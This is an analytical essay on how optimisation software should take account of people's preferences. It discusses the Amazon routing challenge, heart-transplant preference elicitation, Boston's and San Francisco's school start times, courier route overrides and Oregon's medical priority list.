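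The winning entry scored 0.0248 on the judging routes and earned $100,000. The runners-up scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later used inverse optimisation to learn, in effect, how reluctant drivers were to move between zones. Their score of 0.0302 would have put them second.

Most entries did much worse. The fifth-placed team scored 0.0484, according to *Just Passing Through*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun's account of the competition. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (Mesa, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) reports the same average score for a planner that kept zones together and otherwise considered only travel time. So only four of the official entries clearly did better than this simple rule.

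Mesa and colleagues used the same data to compare two ways of planning routes that drivers would like: learning from past routes, and adding a measure of visual attractiveness, such as compactness or the number of crossings. Learning from past routes improved the score from 0.0484 to 0.0413. Adding an attractiveness measure worsened it to between 0.082 and 0.108, depending on the measure. The researchers tried each measure at only one weight, and a smaller weight might have done less harm. Still, designers who assumed that drivers want tidy routes would have predicted these drivers' behaviour less well than designers who ignored appearance.

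Following past habits added little time. Where the software found more than one worthwhile compromise, the route most like past ones took an average of ten minutes longer than the fastest, on drives of about three hours. In one example, the fastest route took 172 minutes and the driver's took 177. A route of 174.5 minutes kept more of the driver's order than the fastest did. But almost 37% of the test routes were in places that no training route had covered, so the software had no past habits to follow there.

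### Whose habits did the software learn?

It isn't clear that the entries learned what drivers value, because Amazon has not released the routes it originally gave the drivers. Cook and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of what their method learned came from the drivers' own decisions and how much came from Amazon's planning process.

The entry by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to suspect the latter. They treated zones with the same label as identical, even in different parts of the country, because training a separate model for each place hardly changed the scores. A model that doesn't distinguish between cities can't have learned where parking is difficult. It probably learned how Amazon numbers its zones and the order in which its software tends to send vans through them. The drivers may also have had practical reasons to follow that order, for instance if warehouse staff loaded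 the packages by zone.

Software that imitates people can also copy their lapses. According to the estimated times in the data, drivers on the 1,107 routes missed 647 of the delivery time windows that some customers had. Cook and colleagues could compute routes that kept each zone together and missed none. But when they added the time windows to their best model, its score got worse, because the routes looked less like the drivers'. Customers would presumably prefer the punctual routes. Even a perfect model of drivers' choices would only show how drivers weigh things like parking and familiar streets. It would not show how much a late package matters to the customer.

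### Asking about patients or about results

Past decisions are an even less suitable guide to organ allocation, where reviews are often meant to change how decisions are made. Researchers can instead ask people what they would choose for others. The design of the questions matters, because people may be better at judging what a system should achieve than how it should achieve it.

One approach is to ask people which of two patients should have priority, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020). In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. When the US transplant network designs scoring rules for organs, it similarly asks participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more in ranking candidates.

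Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. A priority rule is a means to what people want from the whole system, such as longer lives, fewer deaths on the waiting list and fair access. It is hard to predict how a rule will affect these results. For example, giving each heart to the sickest patient might not save the most lives if the sickest patients benefit least from a transplant or if a better match will turn up tomorrow. To answer well, a respondent would have to work out the effects of thousands of allocations. The researchers would rather ask people which results they prefer and have a computer search for the rule that produces them.

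In the clinic road example, "Should someone at kilometre 30 come before someone at kilometre 0?" is a question about priority. "Is it worth adding 1,200 person-km of total travel to cut the longest trip from 30 km to 15?" is a question about results. The second question is easier to answer sensibly, and its answer gives an optimiser an objective.

But people may also care about how a result is achieved. A doctor could think it wrong to pass over the sickest patient on the list, however good the yearly totals. If the questions only cover totals, the doctor has no way to express that view. Questions about individual patients at least show who loses out.

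### Heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare possible results for the whole US heart transplant system. In one comparison, the second option had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year and 2,447 more years of life than the first. But 95 fewer patients got a heart within a year of joining the list, and patients from disadvantaged communities received 55 fewer transplants. Respondents could choose either option or say that it was too close to call.

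The researchers assumed that each person judges a result by scoring it on six aims, multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding them up. Each answer then rules out some combinations of weights, just as the driver's choices narrowed down how much the driver minded a difficult turn. The software chose each question based on earlier answers and stopped when it had estimated the weights closely enough. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each, though one needed 17 and another 74. The results exclude people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average.

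| Aim | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short journeys for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

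To check the weights, the researchers asked everyone ten more questions. Each person's own formula gave exactly the same answer as the person 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% when the researchers left out the answers "too close to call". Most of the misses were near-ties, and agreement rose to 91.2% when the formula was allowed an error of up to 0.1 on its scale. Thirteen respondents had also explained their answers in writing. The researchers gave those explanations to language models to see whether they could predict better than the formula, but the best model got 79.2% of these people's answers right, compared with 82.3% for the formula.

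So a simple sum of six weighted aims describes these respondents fairly well. But there were few of them, and the researchers recruited them through academic communities, so the weights can't be taken to represent the views of patients, donors' families or the American public.

The researchers then averaged everyone's weights to get a single objective, which is itself a value judgement. Suppose the villagers on the clinic road each divide 100 points between total travel and the longest trip, and the clinic moves from kilometre 0 to kilometre 15 if the longest trip gets more than 50. Sixty villagers give the longest trip 40 points and the other forty give it 90. The average is 60, so the clinic moves, although most villagers' own weights would have kept it where it was. Averaging can be defended on the grounds that the forty feel more strongly, which a majority vote would ignore. The heart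 study's respondents also disagreed considerably. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights was larger than the average weight.

The researchers used a computer to learn an allocation policy from data for January to March 2019, with the averaged weights as its objective. They then simulated the policy on the patients and donor hearts of April to December and compared it with three others: the current US policy, one that always gave the heart to whoever would gain the most years of life, and the best policy possible with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors.

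| Result | Current policy | Most years of life | Learned policy | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
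| Average journey of a donor heart, in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of the best attainable score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The gap between 0.95 and 0.66 is less impressive because the learned policy had an advantage. It was optimized for the same weights used to calculate the score, and nobody designed the other policy for those weights. A high score also doesn't show that the respondents, let alone patients, would approve of the policy if they saw it.

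The six separate results are better evidence, because readers can judge them by their own weights. The learned policy beats the current one on all of them except the distance hearts travel. If the simulation is accurate, almost anyone who doesn't care a great deal about short journeys should prefer the learned policy. This conclusion doesn't depend on their exact weights, so the questionnaire wasn't needed to reach it. Simply maximising years of life already scores 0.92.

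The questionnaire made more difference to who gets the hearts. The learned policy yields about 0.1 fewer years of life per donor than the policy that only maximises years of life, but it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. Many people would accept that trade, which a designer might have missed without asking them.

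However, respondents could only weigh the aims on the list, which the researchers had drawn up with clinical experts. Someone who thought that parents of young children should come first, or that nobody should wait more than two years, could not add that to the formula.

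## The case that people must share in making the decision

The people who answered the heart-transplant questionnaire did not choose its six aims, and they had no control over how the researchers used their answers. Some critics of optimisation would object to this even if the resulting policy were excellent, because they think the people affected by a decision must share in making it.

The practical argument for sharing the decision is that people who take part point out what the planner missed and accept the result more readily. The moral argument is that villagers who will depend on a clinic for decades, for example, may be entitled to a say in where it goes, even if the planner would have chosen the same site without them. Evidence about what people accept can help test the practical argument, but it can't settle the moral one.

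### Fair procedures

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision, not of the decision itself. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began studying it in experiments in the 1970s. In mock legal disputes, they found that people thought a trial fairer when they controlled how their own side presented its evidence, even if they lost. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Their opinion of these authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had got what they wanted.

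Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, such as the chance to present one's case, from control over the decision. A school district that surveys parents gives them a little control over the process, but they would need a vote or a veto to have control over the decision.

### Dividing the chores

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied how people react to divisions that meet a mathematical definition of fairness. They used Spliddit, a public website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit for a project. In their first study, 55 people in small groups entered their preferences privately and then saw the website's division. The average fairness rating was about 5 on a seven-point scale, but 30% of participants rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result that low. Lee and Baykal call these ratings "less than fair",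 although 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of these people may have had no strong opinion.

The ratings were low partly because about two-thirds of participants wanted an even split, which Spliddit is not designed to produce. Its chore algorithm is meant to make everybody believe they are doing an equal amount of work, given how much they mind each chore.

Suppose Ann and Ben share seven evenings of cooking and one round of dusting each week. Ann says she would cook ten times to avoid dusting once, while Ben says he would cook twice. Doing all the chores would therefore be as burdensome as cooking 17 times for Ann and 9 times for Ben. A simplified version of the rule gives Ben the dusting, because he minds it less, and divides the cooking so that both carry the same percentage of their own total. Ben then dusts and cooks 1.1 evenings a week on average, and Ann cooks the other 5.9.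 By their own figures, each carries about 35% of their total, but a visitor would see Ann cooking nearly every night.

Ann may have said "ten" only to show that she hates dusting. If she had said "two", as Ben did, and Ben had still done the dusting, she would have cooked 4.5 evenings. Participants in the study did give extreme numbers like this, which distorted the results for the whole group. Others gave false preferences to get what they wanted or to help someone else. Some would have accepted a worse share if another person had a good reason for wanting the better one, but the website could not take this into account.

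In the second experiment, 103 people divided real chores, such as washing dishes and sorting rubbish, and then did them in a laboratory kitchen. Some groups used Spliddit, and the rest had up to ten minutes to discuss how to divide the chores. People in the discussion groups rated their own share at 6 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who used Spliddit. Their ratings of the group's division were 6 and about 4, respectively.

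The interviews suggest two explanations. People who talked could see what the others wanted and adjust the division, so it may have suited them better. They also felt responsible for it. One participant who ended up with a harder job than expected was still content, and said it was nobody's fault because they had volunteered. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the groups that talked had different divisions as well as a different procedure. To test the procedure alone, researchers would have to give both sets of groups the same division of chores.

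Another laboratory study, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), compared transparency with control over the outcome in groups that used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining the standards of fairness that the algorithm met did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how everyone's preferences had led to the result raised some people's ratings of fairness and lowered others'. Letting the group change the division together consistently raised perceived fairness, partly because people who tried to improve the division discovered how hard that was.

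### Boston's school hours

Boston's 125 public schools start at staggered times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. District staff had been routing the buses by hand, and in 2017 the district held a contest to find a better method. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won and describes its work in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019). The team's software needed 530 buses instead of the district's 650. The district cautiously removed only 50 in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for local government, reported that the software was in its third year of use and that staff adjusted its plans by hand during the school year.

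The next project was to change the school hours, most of which dated from 1990. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although doctors recommend starting at 8:30 or later because teenagers fall asleep late. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark. Poorer students tended to have the earliest high-school starts.

The district did consult people. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey, and officials met more than 300 community members at 17 events. The presentation also puts the number of people "engaged" at about 20,000, but its figures add up to that only if they include more than 10,000 website views.

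The survey showed that no schedule could please everybody. Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one large elementary school, each possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Giving more people their preferred hours was also expensive. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on their measure of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses.

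They therefore worked from broader aims that people seemed to agree on: start more high-school students after 8:00, let more elementary pupils out before 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education students, and save money on buses to spend in classrooms, all in an equitable way. The software minimised a weighted combination of measures of these aims, and the team examined tens of thousands of possible trade-offs.

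On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on the aims, and the district published the new hours the next day. According to WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, 105 of the 125 schools would change their hours. The figures below come from Bertsimas and colleagues and from WGBH (2017), another local station.

| Students affected | Existing hours | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
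| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, presented the plan as racially fairer. It was more equal, but it equalized elementary start times by giving every group more early ones. The plan looks better across all ages, with about 54% of students in each major racial group starting between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white students under the existing hours, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. A Black family with a teenager would probably have gained from the plan,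 while one with a six-year-old might well have lost.

Boston's plan would have moved the start of the day at some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. The Boston.com article *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that a city councillor's office counted 17 facing a change of two hours or more. Schools that start at 7:15 finish early in the afternoon, so parents with full-time jobs would have needed more childcare. One local centre already charged over $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6:00.

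More than 80 people signed up to speak at the School Committee's next meeting, where parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The district held another round of public meetings and withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang wrote that the new hours had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. The city kept the new bus routes but, by Goodman's account, gave up as much as $15 million in savings.

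### What the consultation missed

Boston's officials had asked people what they wanted, but a parents' group complained in the Bay State Banner that the district had asked about later starts for high schools and never about earlier ones for elementary schools. Parents had approved of the later starts, but few knew that these would lead to the earlier ones, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018).

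The Boston case also shows a risk in asking people only which results they prefer, as the heart-transplant researchers recommend. Boston got broad agreement on results, but none of the main aims was to keep each school's hours close to the old ones. An optimiser with no penalty for moving a school's day by two hours will do so whenever it helps meet the other aims. Families discovered how much they cared about stability when they saw the schedule.

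Even if a penalty for large changes would have fixed the formula, somebody had to notice that it was needed and decide how much equity to give up for stability. Bertsimas and colleagues propose roughly this kind of fix, writing that they could model the parents' legitimate concerns as further objectives. Goodman agrees that the software could have given more weight to stability, but points out that the schedule would then have been less equitable. Showing families a draft in the spring would probably have revealed that stability was missing in time to fix it. It might not have produced agreement, since families who lost two hours of sleep or childcare could have rejected any version that did this to them.

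### San Francisco's school hours

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, worked with Zhen Lian on a similar problem in San Francisco. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The city's schools started at as many as 18 different times.

In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) argue that policymakers should be able to explore possible schedules without waiting for researchers to run each one. The team used a much simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston, which cut the time to compute a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the options to a few thousand schedules that were cheap enough and put them in a spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes for the conditions they wanted and see the best remaining options, according to UVA Darden,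 the business school where Delarue teaches. Delarue says the team wanted schedules that were "good enough". In Herbert Simon's terms, they were satisficing on cost, which left officials free to choose on other grounds.

The district first approached Delarue in December 2020 and had its new hours by the following April. In August 2021, all 133 schools moved to start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together. The district saves more than $5 million a year on buses.

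Delarue and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that the approach worked. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, states that a majority approved of the changes. Far fewer people seem to have responded. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's poster analysing the survey, reports 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank. The 27,000 is probably the number of people invited, because the district planned to email every family and staff member at its elementary and K–8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools. The survey did not include high schools, whose students the law was mainly meant to help.

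Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral. It depended heavily on what people got:

| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

The district chose all these hours by the same procedure, so the procedure can't explain the gap in satisfaction of more than two points between first and third choices. Satisfaction also varied by race, from 3.68 among Pacific Islander families to 2.90 among American Indian and Alaska Native families. Tyler's interviews had suggested that a fair procedure could matter more than the result, but most of these parents had no part in the procedure, and many may have known little about it.

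### Why two cities are not an experiment

San Francisco let people explore the options, but it also differed from Boston in other ways that could explain why it succeeded. The law required San Francisco to change its high-school hours, so opponents could not simply ask to keep the old ones. Its pupils were also learning online because of the pandemic when officials chose the new schedule, so families would have to rebuild their routines anyway, whereas Boston's families were in the middle of an ordinary school year.

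The two cities also gauged people's reactions at different times. Boston's plan faced its critics within days and never took effect. San Francisco asked people for their views months after the change, when many had got used to it, and Boston never found out how its families would have felt by then. The researchers who compared the two schedules also helped design both, and they have an interest in the new method doing better. A stronger test would randomly choose which districts got the interactive tools, or at least present the same schedule to groups of parents who had been consulted in different ways.

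It is also unclear how much San Francisco's families shared in the decision. A later paper by Martin and two colleagues describes the tools as serving principals and parents as well as administrators, but the press release and UVA Darden's account describe district leaders and policymakers using them. The case is therefore better evidence for letting officials control an optimiser than for letting the public control one.

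### Talking to an optimiser

A spreadsheet with tick boxes suits officials who have time to learn it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested whether a language model could do the same job through conversation. Users tell the model in ordinary words what they want, and the model adjusts the objectives and constraints, runs an optimiser and describes the resulting schedule. The test used a small version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which allows 59,049 schedules.

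The users were also language models. Each played a principal, parent, administrator or transport coordinator and had private instructions for scoring schedules. The score depended on the start time of the user's own school, whether the largest number of students starting at once stayed below a limit (a stand-in for bus costs), and whether the average change in hours stayed below another limit. The limits and the importance of each part varied by user. The researchers wrote 109 of these scoring rules and combined them with vague or precise ways of talking and two kinds of feedback, making 436 users. Some users learned only whether a schedule was the best possible for them, while others also learned what was wrong with it.

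The researchers measured how close each user's final schedule came to that user's highest possible score, and how often it reached that score.

| Exchange between user and system | Users who reached their highest possible score | Average share of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None (default schedule) | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| The same, with users told to share everything at once | 26.3% | 0.75 |
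| Conversation of up to 20 turns | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Telling users to share everything at once helped only a little. In the conversations, a user might ask for a later start and mention crowded buses only after seeing a schedule that caused them. Similarly, parents in Boston found out what they minded from the published hours. Precise speakers reached their highest score in 73.4% of conversations, and vague speakers in 56.9%.

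The system's design also mattered. A general-purpose chatbot that had no background information about the district and wrote its own code succeeded 31.4% of the time. One with that information and four ready-made tools, such as one for forbidding a start time at a particular school, succeeded 65.1% of the time. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the gap between designs was smaller with a newer model.

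Real people might do worse than the simulated users, who could check any schedule against their scoring rule and never changed their minds about what they wanted. A parent has no such rule. Part of the gain also comes from having more attempts, since a user who can reject a schedule and ask for another is more likely to end up with a good one.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of sharing a decision, which is settling on one schedule when people want different ones. Each user talked to the system alone and tried to get their own favourite schedule, and the researchers deliberately built the scoring rules around different schedules. After 436 successful conversations, a district would know much more about what people want, but it could adopt only one schedule and would still have to decide whose preferences to turn down.

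### Who turns up

Open processes can favour people who have the time and confidence to use them. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) describes how Joi Ito, then head of MIT's Media Lab, came to worry about this. He had signed a newspaper article supporting Boston's protesting parents. The designers of the schedule later showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in it was white, though only about 15% of families in the school system are white. Ito concluded that he had helped stop a plan that was better for most people, and that the families who would have gained had probably paid less attention to it.

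Poorer families had their own reasons to object to the plan, so the photograph is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the mostly white crowd in it was defending a privilege. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation, called the plan shameful and argued that parents of colour would find it hardest to adjust because they were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours. A single mother of five told the protest meeting that she couldn't afford after-school care.

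Still, participation can be unequal, even in surveys and small-group discussions. Response rates to Boston's survey were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. In Lee and Baykal's kitchen study, people who tended to lead groups thought the division of tasks was much fairer when they had discussed it than when they had used the algorithm, while less influential people saw little difference. One participant said that taking charge early had let them pick the tasks they wanted.

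Defenders of participation reply that organised groups will influence decisions whether or not officials invite them to. Bertsimas and colleagues themselves warn that when a district changes school hours piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. A formal process can at least recruit people who would otherwise not take part. Ito recommends deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents spends several days discussing a question. Planners can also limit the harm that participants' choices do to others. In *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025), researchers fed residents' and policymakers' views into their model but also tried to ensure that no demographic group would bear an undue burden.

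Parents don't always want decisions to depend on who speaks up. In a 2025 survey experiment, Johnson and Zhang asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. Parents rated algorithms as fairer than the traditional methods, which included petitions from families. They may accept a formula that chooses among children but still expect a say in what it is.

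### Time, and consent that changes nothing

Participation is slow. Lee and Baykal note that discussion doesn't scale to very large groups, and a delivery driver can't wait for a public meeting before setting out. But people can debate a rule once and let software apply it every day, and a decision that will change morning routines across a whole city can usually wait a few months. Boston planned to start its new school hours nine months after publishing the schedule, and ended up losing the whole project. Leaving people out of such rare and disruptive decisions may take longer in the end.

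A more troubling objection is that taking part can make people accept a plan without improving it. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, participants who could comment on a work target thought the procedure was fairer than those who could not. This was true even when the experimenter had already set the target and their comments could not change it, though the effect was larger when they commented before the decision. An official could exploit this by holding meetings after making a decision.

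People can also have a real say in a decision and still be unable to express what matters to them. In 2011, San Francisco began letting families rank schools and using an algorithm to match children to places. By 2018 its school board had voted to replace the system, as *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) recounts. Families were unhappy, and classrooms were divided by race and income because families' preferences were divided that way. Parents could rank only the schools on offer, so they couldn't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby.

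The city had a similar problem in 2024, when it asked residents to help set the weights in a formula for closing schools. Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Data Talk*, written by a critic of the plan, reports that many people found the survey abstract and confusing. Members of an advisory committee also saw that closures would fall overwhelmingly on low-income areas whatever weights the public chose, given the measures the district had picked. The district then doubled the influence of its equity measures but did not reconsider the list of measures.

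Defenders of participation can answer that these residents had too little power, and that people should help choose the measures and limits as well as the weights. *Optimization Meets Participation* takes this approach to drawing school zones. When no map can meet every condition people want, interactive tools help them work out which ones to relax. Officials can also check whether a consultation offers a real choice by computing the plan under many different sets of weights before asking the public. If the same neighbourhoods lose their schools every time, residents need to discuss the measures first.

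## Whether objections are mistakes or evidence

A person overrides a system when they do something other than what it recommended. Researchers can then look at what happened, and the five views predict different results.

If people misjudge good plans, their overrides should make results worse even by their own standards, especially when the problem is too complex to work through in their heads. If people know facts that the software doesn't, such as that a gate is locked, their overrides should help, and others who know the place should make the same change. If the formula omits a value, overrides should worsen the plan's score under that formula but improve something else. If software can learn that value from people's choices, adding it to the formula should make overrides rarer. If people need to share in decisions, the same plan should meet less resistance from those who helped to make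 it, whatever its results.

### Couriers in Shanghai

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) examined 1.4 million parcel deliveries that 1,733 couriers made in Shanghai over six months. The couriers worked for Cainiao, a large Chinese delivery company, and could visit their stops in any order.

The researchers trained a model to predict how long a courier would need to get from one stop to another at a given hour and hand over the parcel. Each time a courier moved on, the researchers computed the fastest route through the remaining stops and checked whether the courier went to that route's first stop. They left out routes with fewer than three stops, and those with more than 19 because they took too long to solve exactly. After further data cleaning, 54,390 routes remained.

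Couriers chose the stop on the computed fastest route 47% of the time. They strongly preferred nearby stops and tended to reject the computed stop once it was about 37% farther away, in both distance and time, than an alternative. According to the model, the couriers' median route took 54% longer than the computed one, and only 6% of their routes were at least as fast.

This looks like a shortcut that saves thought but takes more time. The loss also grew with the problem's difficulty, from a median of 29% on the shorter half of the routes to 80% on the longer half. The median loss was about the same for couriers who had worked more than 11 days as for newer ones, but the newer couriers had more very slow routes.

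However, the 54% figure is weak evidence of how much time the couriers could have saved. The fastest route is by definition the one with the lowest predicted time, so almost any other order will look slower in the same model. (The exceptions arise because the predictions change during the day.) Nobody drove the computed routes, so their real times are unknown. The couriers' actual routes took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted, and the computed ones might well have taken longer than predicted too. The researchers also don't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so many couriers may never have seen the route they supposedly rejected.

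Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul looked for signs that the couriers had knowledge of traffic that the model lacked. A courier who takes a longer route to avoid a jam should finish it sooner than the model predicts. If many detours were of this kind, the routes that were slowest according to the model should have tended to beat their predicted times. They found no such correlation. This is fair evidence that the couriers didn't have superior knowledge of traffic, but couriers also know other things, such as when an office has somebody at reception.

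### When overrides hurt and when they help

Other field studies that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review mostly find that people do worse when they depart from an algorithm's advice. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants in the car industry reduced profits by overriding data-driven recommendations. Ibanez and colleagues (2018) found that radiologists who reordered the scans in their queue tended to do quick cases first and group similar ones, which lowered their productivity. More experienced radiologists reordered more yet were more productive, perhaps because they chose better moments to do it or because they read scans faster.

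Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' decisions about releasing defendants before trial with the recommendations of a risk-scoring algorithm. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked. An average over all the judges would not have revealed this group.

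Some overrides point to a gap in the model. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that managers changed automatic stock orders because of practical factors that the algorithm ignored. Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who rejected the recommended size of box. In some cases the software lacked information and its recommendation was impossible to carry out. In others the recommended box was usable but took more effort to pack, so the model may have left out the cost of labour. If the formula counts only the size of the box, it can recommend one that saves cardboard but takes a worker two extra minutes to pack.

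Overrides therefore seem to help most when the person can see something that the software can't, such as an item that won't fit. They seem to do more harm when the software already has the relevant data and the person replaces a long calculation with a habit. Overrides can also make little difference. In a field experiment by Kawaguchi (2021), people who stocked vending machines often ignored recommendations about which products to offer, and did no worse as a result. They followed the advice more often when the algorithm took their beliefs into account, which is consistent with the view that systems should learn from people.

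Overrides are hard to sort in this way when researchers have only a record of what people did. *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, by Dieter, Caron and Schryen, cites Li and Phillips's study of a large soft-drinks company, whose drivers departed from the planned tour in three out of four deliveries. Dieter and colleagues note that only the drivers' reasons could show how many of these departures came from knowledge of parking or traffic and how many from personal preference.

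Without that information, they assume that habits many drivers share reflect knowledge, while personal preferences vary too much to form a consistent pattern. That is plausible for a street that every local driver avoids at 8:30. But the couriers in Shanghai shared a preference for the nearest stop, which seems to have been mostly a mental shortcut. A common habit is better evidence of knowledge when it is tied to a particular place or time than when people follow it everywhere.

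Dieter and colleagues also write that companies should avoid the worse tours that result from drivers' preferences. But a driver might disagree if they take a slower road because the fast one frightens them.

### What the usual measure leaves out

Most of these studies measure overrides against the system's own objective, such as time or profit. This can show whether people are good at pursuing that objective, but not whether they were right to pursue a different one.

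Suppose a driver with 40 parcels adds 12 minutes to a route to reach several offices while they are open, and so avoids four failed deliveries. If each repeat visit would take five minutes, the detour saves 20 minutes the next day. A study that measures only the first day's travel time will record a loss of 12 minutes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10–15% of packages need redelivering, so failed deliveries are common enough for this to matter. The high-quality Amazon routes were slower than the fastest possible ones but had no failed first attempts.

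A wider measure of time would fix that example, but no measure of time would credit a driver for waiting while an elderly customer comes to the door. Similarly, a judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two children. If researchers score decisions only by whether defendants commit offences or miss court, they can count that release only as a risk.

The same problem can make bad overrides look good. Arora and colleagues (2024) studied delivery drivers who recorded failed attempts they had never made. They did this more often when the customer seemed unlikely to complain. Skipping a stop shortens the route, so judged by travel time alone, these drivers would seem to have improved on the plan. Their choices reflect something they valued, but the company has no reason to add it to the formula.

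Measuring several outcomes makes these cases easier to tell apart, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count. The dispute over Oregon's medical priorities shows how hard this decision can be when the outcomes include people's lives.

### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone-marrow transplant that Medicaid no longer covered, and he died amid wide publicity. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, describes how John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, responded by proposing to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank all treatments, and the legislature would fund them from the top of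 the list until the money ran out.

The Health Services Commission began by ranking treatments with a formula, which Baker (1999) explains in lecture notes on cost-effectiveness. The commission scored states of health from 0 (dead) to 1 (healthy). For each treatment, it estimated the probability of each outcome with and without the treatment, and used the scores to calculate the average improvement in a patient's quality of life. It multiplied this improvement by the number of years it would last to get the treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years. It then divided the treatment's cost by this benefit and put the treatments with the lowest cost per quality-adjusted life year at the top of the list. If the data are right, funding treatments in this order buys close to the largest total benefit that a budget allows.

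*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes in detail the telephone survey that produced the scores. Interviewers made about 4,500 calls and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to imagine each of six limits on daily life and 23 symptoms as permanent, and to rate it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). A year with chronic pain, stiffness or similar discomfort counted as 0.747 of a healthy year.

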